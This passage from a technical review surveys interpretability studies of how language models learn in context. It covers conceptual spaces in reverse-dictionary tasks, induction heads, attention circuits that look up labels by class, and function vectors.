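Some of the same researchers later gave models a reverse dictionary task, in which the answer does not appear in the prompt (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). Each demonstration consists of a description, an arrow and the word for the thing described. The model then has to name the concept that fits a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite".

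The descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. One fifth of the objects supplied the demonstrations and the rest were test inputs. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word or a listed synonym. LLaMA3-70B, a later and ten times larger model from Meta, named 79.51% of the concepts correctly with one demonstration and 89.45% with 24. Going beyond 24 made little difference. Accuracy on unseen inputs was high, unlike in the tagging experiment, and literal copying cannot explain it.

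The ability also extended beyond the original descriptions. Accuracy was 83.00% on descriptions reworded by GPT-3.5 and 71.59% on a much broader set of 21,402 concepts, which included verbs and adjectives. Accuracy may have dropped on the reworded descriptions partly because the model had memorised some of the originals from its training data, or because the new wording was less precise. Scrambling all the words in a description lowered accuracy to 77.52%, so word order helps, but the model can often find the answer from the keywords alone.

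The role of the demonstrations is less clear. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same task, included a prompt with no demonstrations, which continued the description with "can be called as". LLaMA2-13B named 57.2% of the concepts this way, compared with 78.3% after 24 demonstrations. Evidently the model could already match many of the descriptions to words, and the demonstrations mainly showed it what sort of answer to give, which is task selection.

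Xu and colleagues looked for a conceptual space by comparing how LLaMA3-70B arranged the concepts after different prompts. They took each concept's vector at the arrow, from the second-to-last layer, and computed its similarity to every other concept's vector. They then ranked all pairs of concepts by similarity and correlated the rankings from two prompts. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "spoon" after both prompts, this counts towards agreement even if the vectors have changed. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

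The arrangement after one demonstration had an agreement of 0.800 with the arrangement after 120, and after 24 demonstrations the agreement was 0.970. Most of the structure was therefore in place after a single example, and different sets of demonstrations led to nearly the same result. Xu and colleagues describe the structure as independent of context. The demonstrations seem to bring the model more consistently into a space that it learned in training, whereas in the 2023 proposal they establish the space.

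Agreement with the 120-demonstration arrangement rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.976). But these vectors also come from just before the answer, where two prompts that make the model produce the same correct words should have similar vectors anyway, so at least part of this correlation is to be expected.

### How much of the arrangement comes from the answer

The later studies deal better with the circularity. To test whether the vectors grouped concepts into categories such as animals and food, they left each concept out of its category's prototype before classifying it. In the 2025 study, this gave 90.64% accuracy on 962 concepts in 23 categories, compared with 77.86% for FastText, a standard set of fixed word vectors. The category names did not appear in the task, and each concept led to a different answer, so these clusters do not simply reflect one repeated label.

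Assigning each concept to the category of its single nearest neighbour worked nearly as well as using prototypes. A model could therefore use this arrangement to categorise concepts by comparing them with either category averages or individual examples. The result does not show which comparison a model makes, if it makes either.

The words for animals may still resemble each other as outputs. Xu and colleagues controlled for this in 2024 with a task in which the model only had to repeat a word after the arrow, so it was about to produce the same word as in the reverse dictionary task but didn't need to work out a concept. They also tried vectors from just before the arrow, and prompts whose demonstrations paired descriptions with the wrong words. The following table shows how accurately concepts were sorted into categories for four of their 15 models.

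| Model | Reverse dictionary | Repeating the word | Before the arrow | Wrong words in demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 90.6% | 71.5% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 90.4% | 87.1% | 75.9% | 57.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.5% | 86.7% | 73.7% | 45.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90.7% | 84.4% | 72.6% | 89.5% |

Repeating the word gave a less orderly arrangement in every model, so the answer a model is about to give can't fully explain the structure. The difference was only 3.3 points in LLaMA2-13B, where the answer may account for most of the structure, but more than 50 points in the original LLaMA-13B.

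The prompts that pair descriptions with wrong words are better evidence that demonstrations matter. After such a prompt, Mistral-7B named only 1.8% of the concepts, and its vectors no longer grouped the concepts well. Pythia-6.9B still named 47.0% and kept nearly the same arrangement. Pythia-6.9B seems to have largely ignored the pairings, while Mistral-7B seems to have learned from them that the answer need not fit the description, so the demonstrations seem to have determined whether Mistral-7B worked out the concept at all.

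The 2025 study also compared LLaMA3-70B's vectors with human judgements from a task in which people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. After 48 demonstrations, the vectors predicted 52.41% of these choices. Guessing would get a third right, and disagreement between people sets a ceiling of about 68%. The predictions failed most often when people had based their choice on colour or texture.

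In another test, two demonstrations gave the ends of a scale, such as the smallest and largest animals. Xu and colleagues subtracted the vector for one end from the vector for the other to get a direction for size, and located the other animals along it. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.817. Of the study's results, this comes closest to showing that demonstrations reshape a space, since a whale would have a different place on a scale of danger. But the prompt asked the model to rate each animal, so its vectors may again mostly reflect the number it was about to give.

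### One false label among correct ones

Xu and colleagues also test copying directly against naming. For example, the test input might be "Earth's natural satellite", with the prompt containing this exact description labelled "K". The other demonstrations correctly describe other objects. Copying gives "K", while naming the concept gives "moon", which does not appear in the prompt.

When the only demonstration paired a concept with a false label, LLaMA3-70B copied the label. As correct demonstrations of other concepts were added, the model gradually switched to the right word. This happened whether the false label was a capital letter, a random string of letters or an unrelated word.

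A pure copying mechanism would not behave like this, because the false pair remains the only exact match for the test description however many other objects the prompt names. The right word has to come from the model's weights, and the other demonstrations have to make the model more likely to use it. Since none of them mentions the moon, they presumably do this by showing that each answer names the thing described.

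Longer prompts could also weaken copying simply because the false pair competes with more text. In one experiment in *In-Context Fixation* (2026), every label in the prompt was one of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42–67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer, "dog". So more demonstrations do not restore the right answer if their labels are all nonsense. The tasks were different and the largest model had 8 billion parameters, but both results suggest that the labels in the rest of the prompt determine which kind of answer the models favour.

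When Xu and colleagues replaced the false label with the correct word, accuracy fell slightly as they added demonstrations, and eventually dropped below its usual level for unseen descriptions. The decline is odd if the model can simply copy the word, and they attribute it to subtle conflicts in which the other concepts outweigh the identical one.

The smaller LLaMA3-8B also shifted from the false label towards the right word, but it never regained its normal accuracy. It did especially badly when the false label was a letter or a random string. Overcoming a misleading exact match therefore seems to depend on the model, so we can't assume that the result for LLaMA3-70B applies to LLaMA-7B in the tagging experiment.

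The false-label test answers the objection about copying for this task, but it is weaker evidence for a conceptual space because it measures the model's answers and not its vectors. A model could give the same results by recognising the task as "name the thing described" and recalling the word, without comparing concepts by distance.

### Whether the model uses the arrangement

An orderly arrangement may exist without the model using it. Xu and colleagues (2025) note that models don't necessarily draw on such representations when they generate ordinary text. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses simple regression methods as stand-ins for in-context learning, using tasks that vary along only a few underlying dimensions. Under certain assumptions about the data, the main errors grow with the number of these dimensions and not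 with the length of the input vectors. The paper predicts that information about the task should be concentrated in a small part of the model's activation space, but finding it there would not prove that the model relies on it.

A clearer test uses a prompt whose structure has nothing to do with the usual meanings of its words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and generated a text by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. As Llama-3.1-8B read this text, its vectors for the words gradually took on the layout of the grid. The researchers concluded that this layout lets the model predict valid next words.

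*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier must be its neighbour, so copying it is always a valid move. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to about 40%, while removing 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The vectors still formed a grid without the strongest induction heads, so the grid is not enough for good predictions.

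Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads destroyed the grid and reduced accuracy to about 30%. These heads add information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Arditi reproduced the effect with random vectors by adding to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Reduced to two dimensions, the mixed vectors formed a clear grid after this single step. It doesn't explain why the grid in the real model becomes visible only late in the text, since previous-token heads are active from the beginning. The argument also applies only to a task that copying can solve, so it does not carry over to the reverse dictionary.

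In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying and inferred structure operate together. They arranged words on a grid and on a ring, and moved the final vector from a run on one structure into a run on the other. In late layers, this carried over the preference for the first structure's neighbours, including pairs that the receiving prompt had never shown. However, the prompt that supplied the vector could have shown those pairs. Induction heads may already have copied an answer into the vector by a late layer, so this result does not rule out copying.

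Their other intervention is more convincing. They averaged the difference between grid vectors and ring vectors, and added this one direction to new runs on the ring. This recovered about 45% of the difference in preference between the two structures, while adding random directions had almost no effect. So a general signal for "grid" or "ring" influences the predictions, though it was much less effective for particular pairs that the prompt hadn't shown.

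In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a structure for a new task. After the random walk, they gave four open models demonstrations of a rule on the grid, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. The vectors from the walk reflected the grid well, but the models applied the rule with only about 40% accuracy at best. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not too difficult for them. The vectors for the same words also reflected the grid less accurately in the demonstrations of the rule than in the walk, although the demonstrations were where the models needed it.

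## How a model looks up a label by the class of the input

Researchers have traced how a model gets from the demonstrations to a label in simple classification tasks, and the process is close to class matching. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three steps. Suppose the prompt labels "We laughed all evening" as "dax" and "Dinner arrived late and cold" as "fep", and the test input is "The hotel lost our booking".

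1. The model encodes each sentence, including the test input, in the residual stream at the token just before the label, such as a colon or an arrow.
2. Attention heads copy each demonstration's encoding onto its label token. The vector at "fep" now also reflects an unpleasant experience.
3. At the final arrow, other heads compare the encoding of the test input with the encodings stored at the labels. They attend most to the similar ones and copy those labels, in this case "fep".

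Steps 2 and 3 have the form of an induction circuit, but they match on the encoding of a sentence instead of the identity of a token. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) had already proposed that label words gather information from the demonstrations in early layers and that later layers read it out. Cho and colleagues add an intermediate step, in which the information first collects at the token before the label.

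### Testing the three steps

Cho and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets of sentences, usually with four demonstrations in the prompt. To check whether the models' internal vectors encoded the class of a test input, they assigned each input to the class with the nearest prototype, using prototypes built from 256 separate labelled examples. In Llama 3 70B, vectors from layer 34 of 80 gave the right class 84.3% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the model's own answers. The prototypes were based on far more labelled examples than the prompt contained, but the result still shows that the class was available less than halfway through the network.

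To study the merging step, Cho and colleagues compared demonstrations with correct labels to demonstrations with wrong ones. About the same number of heads copied the encoding either way, so copying doesn't depend on whether the label suits the sentence. To study retrieval, they looked at heads that attend strongly from the final token to the labels. More than half did not favour the correct label. They think such heads explain why models are biased towards whichever label is most common in the prompt.

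They then cut the attention connections for each step in all layers of Llama 3 8B. The intact model was 68.6% accurate with four demonstrations and 50.7% accurate with none.

| Connection removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Same number of random connections removed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration sentences to the token before each label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Test input to the final token | −28.4 | −0.6 |
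| Token before each label to the label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the final token | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Disconnecting the labels from the final token removed about 10 of the 18 points that the demonstrations had added. Cho and colleagues call the circuit dominant, which seems a little strong for slightly more than half of the gain, though they also say that other mechanisms run in parallel.

The small loss from cutting the merging step is harder to explain. If labels received the class of the sentence only through the preceding token, this cut should do about as much damage as cutting off the labels altogether. Presumably the labels can also get this information directly from the sentence. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (*Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, 2025) found such a direct connection largely sufficient in Google's Gemma-2 2B, although with different tasks and a different prompt format.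 They also point out that removing a connection can show that it contributes, but not that the proposed mechanism is sufficient.

A lookup can only return labels that are in the prompt. When Cho and colleagues left out every demonstration with the correct label, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell to 33.4%, well below its accuracy with no demonstrations. Accuracy then rose by 23 points when they cut the connection from the labels to the final token, so the lookup was lowering accuracy in this case.

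In one reported counterexample, Llama 3 70B named Michael Jordan's profession with a probability of about 1.00 after three demonstrations pairing people with their professions, even though no demonstration had that label. Without demonstrations, the probability was 0.89. In the layer where retrieval was usually strongest, most of the attention went to the first token of the prompt and little to the labels. The model seems to be able to answer without using the lookup.

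### Attention as a weighted vote

The retrieval step resembles Nadaraya-Watson regression, a statistical method from 1964 that predicts the outcome of a new case by averaging known outcomes, with more weight on similar cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes softmax attention as a version of this method with an exponential measure of similarity. If $q$ is the query at the final token and $k_i$ the key at the label of demonstration $i$, the share of the vote for label $y$ is

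$$\text{vote}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j} \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

In the earlier prompt, a green diamond is a dax, while a purple circle and a purple diamond are feps. Suppose a head adds one point to the score for a matching colour and one for a matching shape. For "emerald rhombus", the green diamond scores 2, the purple diamond 1 and the purple circle 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so "dax" gets 67% of the weight even though "fep" appears twice. For the green circle, the green diamond and the purple circle both score 1. The purple diamond scores 0 but still gets some weight, which brings the total for "fep" to 58%.

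Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*, argue that a model's predictions approach kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows. They also reconstructed the predictions of large language models from attention weights with high accuracy. The theory would explain why demonstrations similar to the test input help. Cho and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why the order of the demonstrations matters, since kernel regression averages over them and an average is the same in any order.

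*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes that classical Nadaraya-Watson regression measures similarity by the geometric distance between inputs, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity from the outcomes it has to predict. A language model could therefore treat sentences as alike or different depending on which distinctions helped it predict text in training.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, examined individual attention heads. In one example, the prompt to GPT-2 large labelled "love" and "like" as "bar", and "eight" and "two" as "foo", and the model had to label "one". In an important head, the value vector at the label after "two" resembled the word "foo", while the key vector there resembled number words such as "three" and "twelve". The value therefore contained the label, and the key contained information about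 the input before it.

Yu and Ananiadou then identified 12 heads in Llama-7B and 12 in GPT-J, about 1% of the total in Llama. On sentence classification with "foo" and "bar" as labels, disabling these heads reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models hadn't simply lost the ability to match. Half of the heads favoured "foo" and half "bar". Disabling the "foo" heads in Llama reduced accuracy from 86% to almost zero when "foo" was correct, but raised it from 89% to 99% when "bar" was correct.

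In their prompts, the two demonstrations of the correct class always came last, so a model that repeated the latest label would have got every answer right. The results therefore can't distinguish matching by class from a preference for recent labels.

### What the label token stores

Andrew Gao and William Gao separate the two much better in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have no instruction tuning. Each prompt contained short texts from two classes, such as animals and food, usually with arbitrary labels. They patched activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in one sentence or in the labels. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other.

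According to Gao and Gao, each label token comes to hold both the label's identity and the class of its sentence. The identity comes from the token itself. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers add the class by attending from the label back to the sentence. Later heads read the class through the key and the label through the value, as in a dictionary lookup.

The following results for Qwen3-4B support this. The last two columns show how much of each change reappeared when Gao and Gao moved only the values or only the keys at the label tokens, for the eight heads that matched most sharply.

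| Change to the prompt | Change in margin (nats) | Through the values | Through the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from that prompt changed it by more than 0.06. The answer evidently depends on the sentence's class and hardly at all on which sentence of that class is used.

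For the exchanged labels, Gao and Gao also moved the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, which reproduced the effect exactly. They point out that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts are otherwise identical. A more informative test moved only the values in layers 21 to 29 and reproduced 86% of the effect.

The evidence for the keys is less complete. Patching the label tokens in the same layers accounted for −2.35 of the −2.87 nats caused by changing the sentence. The paper's text attributes this to the keys, but its table lists keys and values together. The clean separation of keys from values therefore comes from the eight sharpest heads, which accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. Changing a sentence also had a much smaller effect in the other two models (−0.33 nats in SmolLM3-3B and −0.23 in Llama-3.2-3B).

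### From the match to the answer

The heads that perform the lookup are called readers, and Qwen3-4B has about ninety of them in its upper layers. Gao and Gao took the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with a sentence of the other class and inserted them into the original run. This reproduced about 60% of the full difference between the two prompts, −1.08 of −1.80 nats with rare words as labels and −0.54 of −0.95 with short symbols such as "foo". Twenty readers reproduced the entire difference in SmolLM3-3B and about half of it in Llama-3.2-3B. A large share of the effect therefore passes through these heads, but in Qwen and Llama much of it may take other routes.

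Removing the twenty readers made Qwen lose 0.74 nats on new prompts, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. No single reader is essential. Gao and Gao found that no head contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When they removed 17 of the twenty readers and amplified the other three fourfold, the model recovered only part of its loss. The missing readers must have carried some information that the other three lacked, so weak output can't be the whole reason the model has so many.

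To look up a label, the model matches the class of the test input with the class stored at the labels. In Qwen, two heads write the test input's class into the vector at the final arrow. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt whose test input had the other class reproduced 40% of the change caused by switching the test input itself. The direction the heads write is almost unrelated to the direction that stores the class at the labels, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. The readers' query and key matrices align the two directions, so the match doesn't require them to be similar already. In SmolLM3 and Llama, many heads together write the test input's class.

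To test whether the heads they had identified were enough, Gao and Gao kept only those heads active at the final position and replaced the outputs of all the others with values from similar prompts. An initial set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of Qwen's margin. Adding 110 heads, found in a later experiment with ordinary words as labels, raised the margin above that of the intact model. A random set of the same size did much worse. But the replacement affected only the final position, so all the heads were still active when the model built the entries at the label tokens. The test therefore supports the account of how the model reads the labels, but not the account of how it stores the classes there. The full set of 189 is also large, at about a sixth of the model's heads.

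### The gate that opens the lookup

A model that copied a label after every arrow would make many mistakes. Gao and Gao found that the lookup depends on whether any label in the prompt has appeared more than once. Qwen retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. A label that appeared only once could still be retrieved if other labels repeated.

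The gate works through the attention sink at the first token, which takes up whatever attention a reader does not spend on the labels. Let $N$ be the number of stored labels and $n$ the number whose class matches the test input. If matching labels have a logit (an attention score before the softmax) of $L$, the others a logit of 0 and the sink a logit of $S$, the matching labels receive

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + e^{S}}$$

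of the attention, ignoring all other tokens. With invented values of 12 labels, 6 matches and $L = 2$, the matching labels contribute $6e^2 \approx 44.3$ and the others 6. A sink logit of 4 adds 54.6, so the matches get 44.3/104.9, or about 42%. Lowering the sink logit to 2 reduces its contribution to 7.4, and the matches get 44.3/57.7, or about 77%.

The gate makes the lookup stronger but not more selective. The ratio between matching and non-matching labels is 7.4 to 1 with or without the gate.

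In the real model, the signal for a repeated label is a direction in the residual stream at the final arrow. Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts in which no label repeated. In three strong readers, the sink's logit fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels, while random directions changed it by at most 0.2 nats. The gap between matching and non-matching labels also widened by 0.34 to 0.48 nats, so the real gate improves selectivity a little too.

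After Gao and Gao fitted the formula's constants to each head, it predicted attention on prompts with 12 demonstrations to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also worked reasonably well on prompts with only one matching label, which they had not used for fitting, but failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations. In the invented example with the higher sink logit, going from 6 matches among 12 labels to 9 among 18 should raise the matching labels' share of attention from 42% to 51%. In one reader in Qwen, it rose only from 18% to 19%. Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are, and Gao and Gao do not know why.

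They also trained very small transformers to see when a gate develops. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was unpredictable unless a label repeated, so a lookup could help only after a repetition. All four models that learned this task developed a gate, but when the lookup always gave the right answer, none of the six models did. The gate in larger models may therefore be a learned response to text in which a single pairing often isn't worth copying.

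How repetition affects the gate is less certain outside Qwen. In Qwen, sixteen early heads detect repeated labels, and removing them weakened the signal and lowered the margin when labels repeated. Removing the corresponding heads in SmolLM3 instead raised the margin by 0.90 nats. Even in Qwen, only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passes through the queries of the twenty readers. Llama's gate is much weaker, and Llama gives a label in 67% of prompts with no repetition, compared with 10% for Qwen.

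### Correcting for the latest label

The readers give higher scores to labels from more recent demonstrations. In Qwen, the last label scores 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than the first. Gao and Gao found 24 other heads, which they call brakes, that lower the probability of the last label. Removing them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model then tended to choose the last label.

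The correction works only on average. Even with the brakes in place, changing the order of the demonstrations shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts, though the mean margin stayed the same. Yu and Ananiadou attributed the preference for recent labels to position information in the attention scores, and removing that information from the heads they selected reduced the preference by 17%. The lookup therefore isn't purely a vote by similarity, although the brakes bring it closer to one.

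### Meaningful labels and other models

When Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food", Qwen's margin rose to 5.40 nats. When they swapped the labels, it was 0.35. Half the sum of the two margins, about 2.9, measures how strongly the answer follows the demonstrations, and half the difference, about 2.5, measures how strongly it follows the meanings of the label words. The influence of word meaning comes mostly from outside the lookup circuit, and it opposes the circuit when the labels are swapped.

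The lookup also involved many more heads with ordinary words. In Qwen, the 110 heads that Gao and Gao added for this experiment were mostly readers and brakes. Gao and Gao had expected to find at most ten heads in the last layers, but they found 37.

In contrast, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) found in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* that heads attending to labels mainly identify the possible labels, while heads attending to the test input select the correct one. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of the first group reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of the second group reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but the share of valid labels by only about 10.

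With labels such as "positive" and "negative", a model can often work out the right one from the test input and what the labels mean, so this division of labour needn't conflict with the lookup. But heads in the second group also mattered when the labels were arbitrary. They may include heads that encode the class of the test input, which the readers need for the match. Neither paper tests this explanation. In any case, the model still has to get the link between complaints and "fep" from the demonstrations.

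Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a gate in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effects of removing each reader separately add up to a loss of 2.1 nats in the smallest model and 5.9 in the largest. The combined effect of the brakes fell from 3.8 to 3.3 nats between the two largest models, although Gao and Gao had predicted that it would also grow with every increase in size.

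Whether a model has readers may depend on its training as well as its size. OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, never developed readers that match by class, even after about 4 trillion training tokens. Its 7-billion-parameter version could do the task by 630 billion tokens.

The circuit's 189 heads, identified in the Qwen3-4B base model, also carried the lookup after instruction tuning. Tuning made both the demonstrations and word meaning about 2.5 times as influential. Gao and Gao had expected only the influence of word meaning to grow.

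### New inputs and unrepresented classes

If this account is right, the wording of a test input should matter mainly because it affects which class the model assigns to the input. The lookup should also work for a complaint in verse or in another language, as long as the model represents it as a complaint. Gao and Gao did not systematically vary how much the test inputs differed from the demonstrations, so this is an inference from the mechanism.

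Gao and Gao found that the lookup fails for some classes. The models never learned to sort by parity, by the third letter of a word or by rules about digits, no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contained. For these classes, they found no simple direction separating one class from the other in the vectors at the arrow. By the same reasoning, these models may have nothing to match when a rule compares the lengths of the colour word and the shape word.

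Gao and Gao also inserted a usable class direction by hand, both at the labels that matched the test input and at the final arrow. This raised accuracy on parity prompts from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit can evidently use a class once the model represents it. But to choose which labels to mark, they had to know which demonstrations matched, which the model couldn't work out. They describe the link between missing representations and failed learning as correlational.

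They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, and they found no step that resembles fitting a rule. The setting is narrow, with mostly two classes, short sentences, single-token labels and at most 12 demonstrations. Looking up the class is enough to solve these prompts, so there is little reason to expect a model to do anything more elaborate on them.

The account also leaves open how the model selects the relevant class. A sentence has a topic, a tone and a language, and the demonstrations may need to show which of these determines the label. If the demonstrations influence what the writer heads store or what the reader heads compare, the model could be inferring part of the rule before the lookup.

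Experiments by Bakalova and colleagues suggest where this could happen. They blocked all communication between demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B, so the model had to process each one separately and combine them only at the end. The model kept at least 85% of its usual accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. With ten demonstrations, restoring some connections between them brought accuracy back to at least 90% of normal. These connections mattered more when the demonstrations fitted two different tasks. None of the tasks was sentence classification, so it is unclear whether earlier demonstrations also affect which class the model stores at a label.

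## Few-shot answers that cannot be copied from the prompt

Language models have long been able to complete "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →" with "Nairobi", which isn't in the prompt, so copying can't explain all of in-context learning. It could still explain most of it, or models might have to learn to copy before they can learn anything more abstract. Researchers have tested both ideas by removing attention heads from trained models and by changing how models train.

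### A vector that encodes the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that demonstrate antonyms and averaged the residual-stream vector at the last token, after layer 12. They then added this average while the model read a single new word with no demonstrations. The model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time, so the average must encode something about the task.

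To find the heads responsible, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran the model on many correct prompts for a task $t$ and averaged what each head $h$ wrote at the final position. The prompts ask about different countries, so the average $\bar a_h^t$ keeps what they have in common and blurs the individual answers.
2. They shuffled the outputs in the demonstrations, so that France might go with Tokyo, and ran the model on this corrupted prompt $\tilde p$. They replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose.
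3. They averaged this rise over prompts and tasks, picked the heads with the largest values, and added up those heads' averages for the task.

In symbols, with $f(\cdot)[y]$ for the probability of $y$ and $A$ for the selected heads, the score and the function vector are

$$s(h) = f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y], \qquad v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^t$$

If the probability of "Nairobi" were 0.30 on the shuffled prompt and rose to 0.36 when one head's output was replaced, that head would score 0.06 on this prompt.

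A function vector built from ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, added about a third of the way through the network, raised accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks. The simpler layer average reached only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only test inputs that the model had got right with ten proper demonstrations, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. On shuffled prompts, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%, but this test is easier because a model can often guess the task from the mismatched pairs.

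The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J continued with an antonym 0.3% of the time, and 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector added. The effect disappeared when the vector was added in late layers, so the vector seems to trigger later computation rather than contain the answer.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing with a different method. They followed the demonstrations with an irrelevant test input, such as "Plum", and took the whole vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. They inserted this vector at the same layer while running the model on a prompt that contained only the real test input and an arrow. Across 18 tasks, the model kept about 80–90% of its usual accuracy with demonstrations. Without the inserted vector, accuracy was only 10–20%.

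In another experiment, the demonstrations stayed in the prompt, but the inserted vector came from a different task. When the demonstrations called for the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts calling for the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. Both items were in the prompt, so even when the model can copy its answer, it can depend on an encoding of what to copy.

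Hendel and colleagues also checked which words the vectors most resembled. For country-to-capital prompts, the list included "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", so part of the vector may just favour a certain kind of output. Todd and colleagues tested this and found that the favoured words alone weren't enough to rebuild a working vector.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extracts function vectors without patching, using how far each head's output on a task departs from its predicted average behaviour. The existence of these vectors therefore doesn't depend on one way of choosing heads.

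A function vector fits task selection well, since it contains no information about Kenya and works only if the weights already link countries to capitals. It is weaker evidence for rule inference, because a model would have learned nearly all of these tasks in training.

### Telling the two kinds of head apart

The heads that Todd and colleagues selected mostly attend to the outputs of the demonstrations. Induction heads would do this too, although some of the selected heads didn't show the pattern on other texts with repeated tokens. Perhaps the two groups were largely the same heads.

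Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt examined this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They gave every head an induction score, which is the prefix-matching score, and a function-vector score, which is the rise in probability described above. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads were also slightly deeper in the network.

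However, in most models the top function-vector heads also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the strongest induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that encode the task, which probably explains much of the performance loss in earlier ablation studies.

To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average across the tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads, with ten demonstrations each. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it a great deal, and the gap widened with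 model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. They are chosen because they improve few-shot answers, while induction heads are chosen by where they attend in random text, so we would expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot answers. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. However, the bias can't explain the more surprising half of the result, that induction heads mattered no more than random heads in the larger models.

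*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on three new models: an ordinary one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs the same layers several times. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot answers. But removing a larger share of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, so how much a model needs induction heads may depend partly on its architecture.

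*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers". If some of these heads counteract others, removing them all at once shows only the net effect and could understate what the writers do.

### Why the older measure pointed to induction heads

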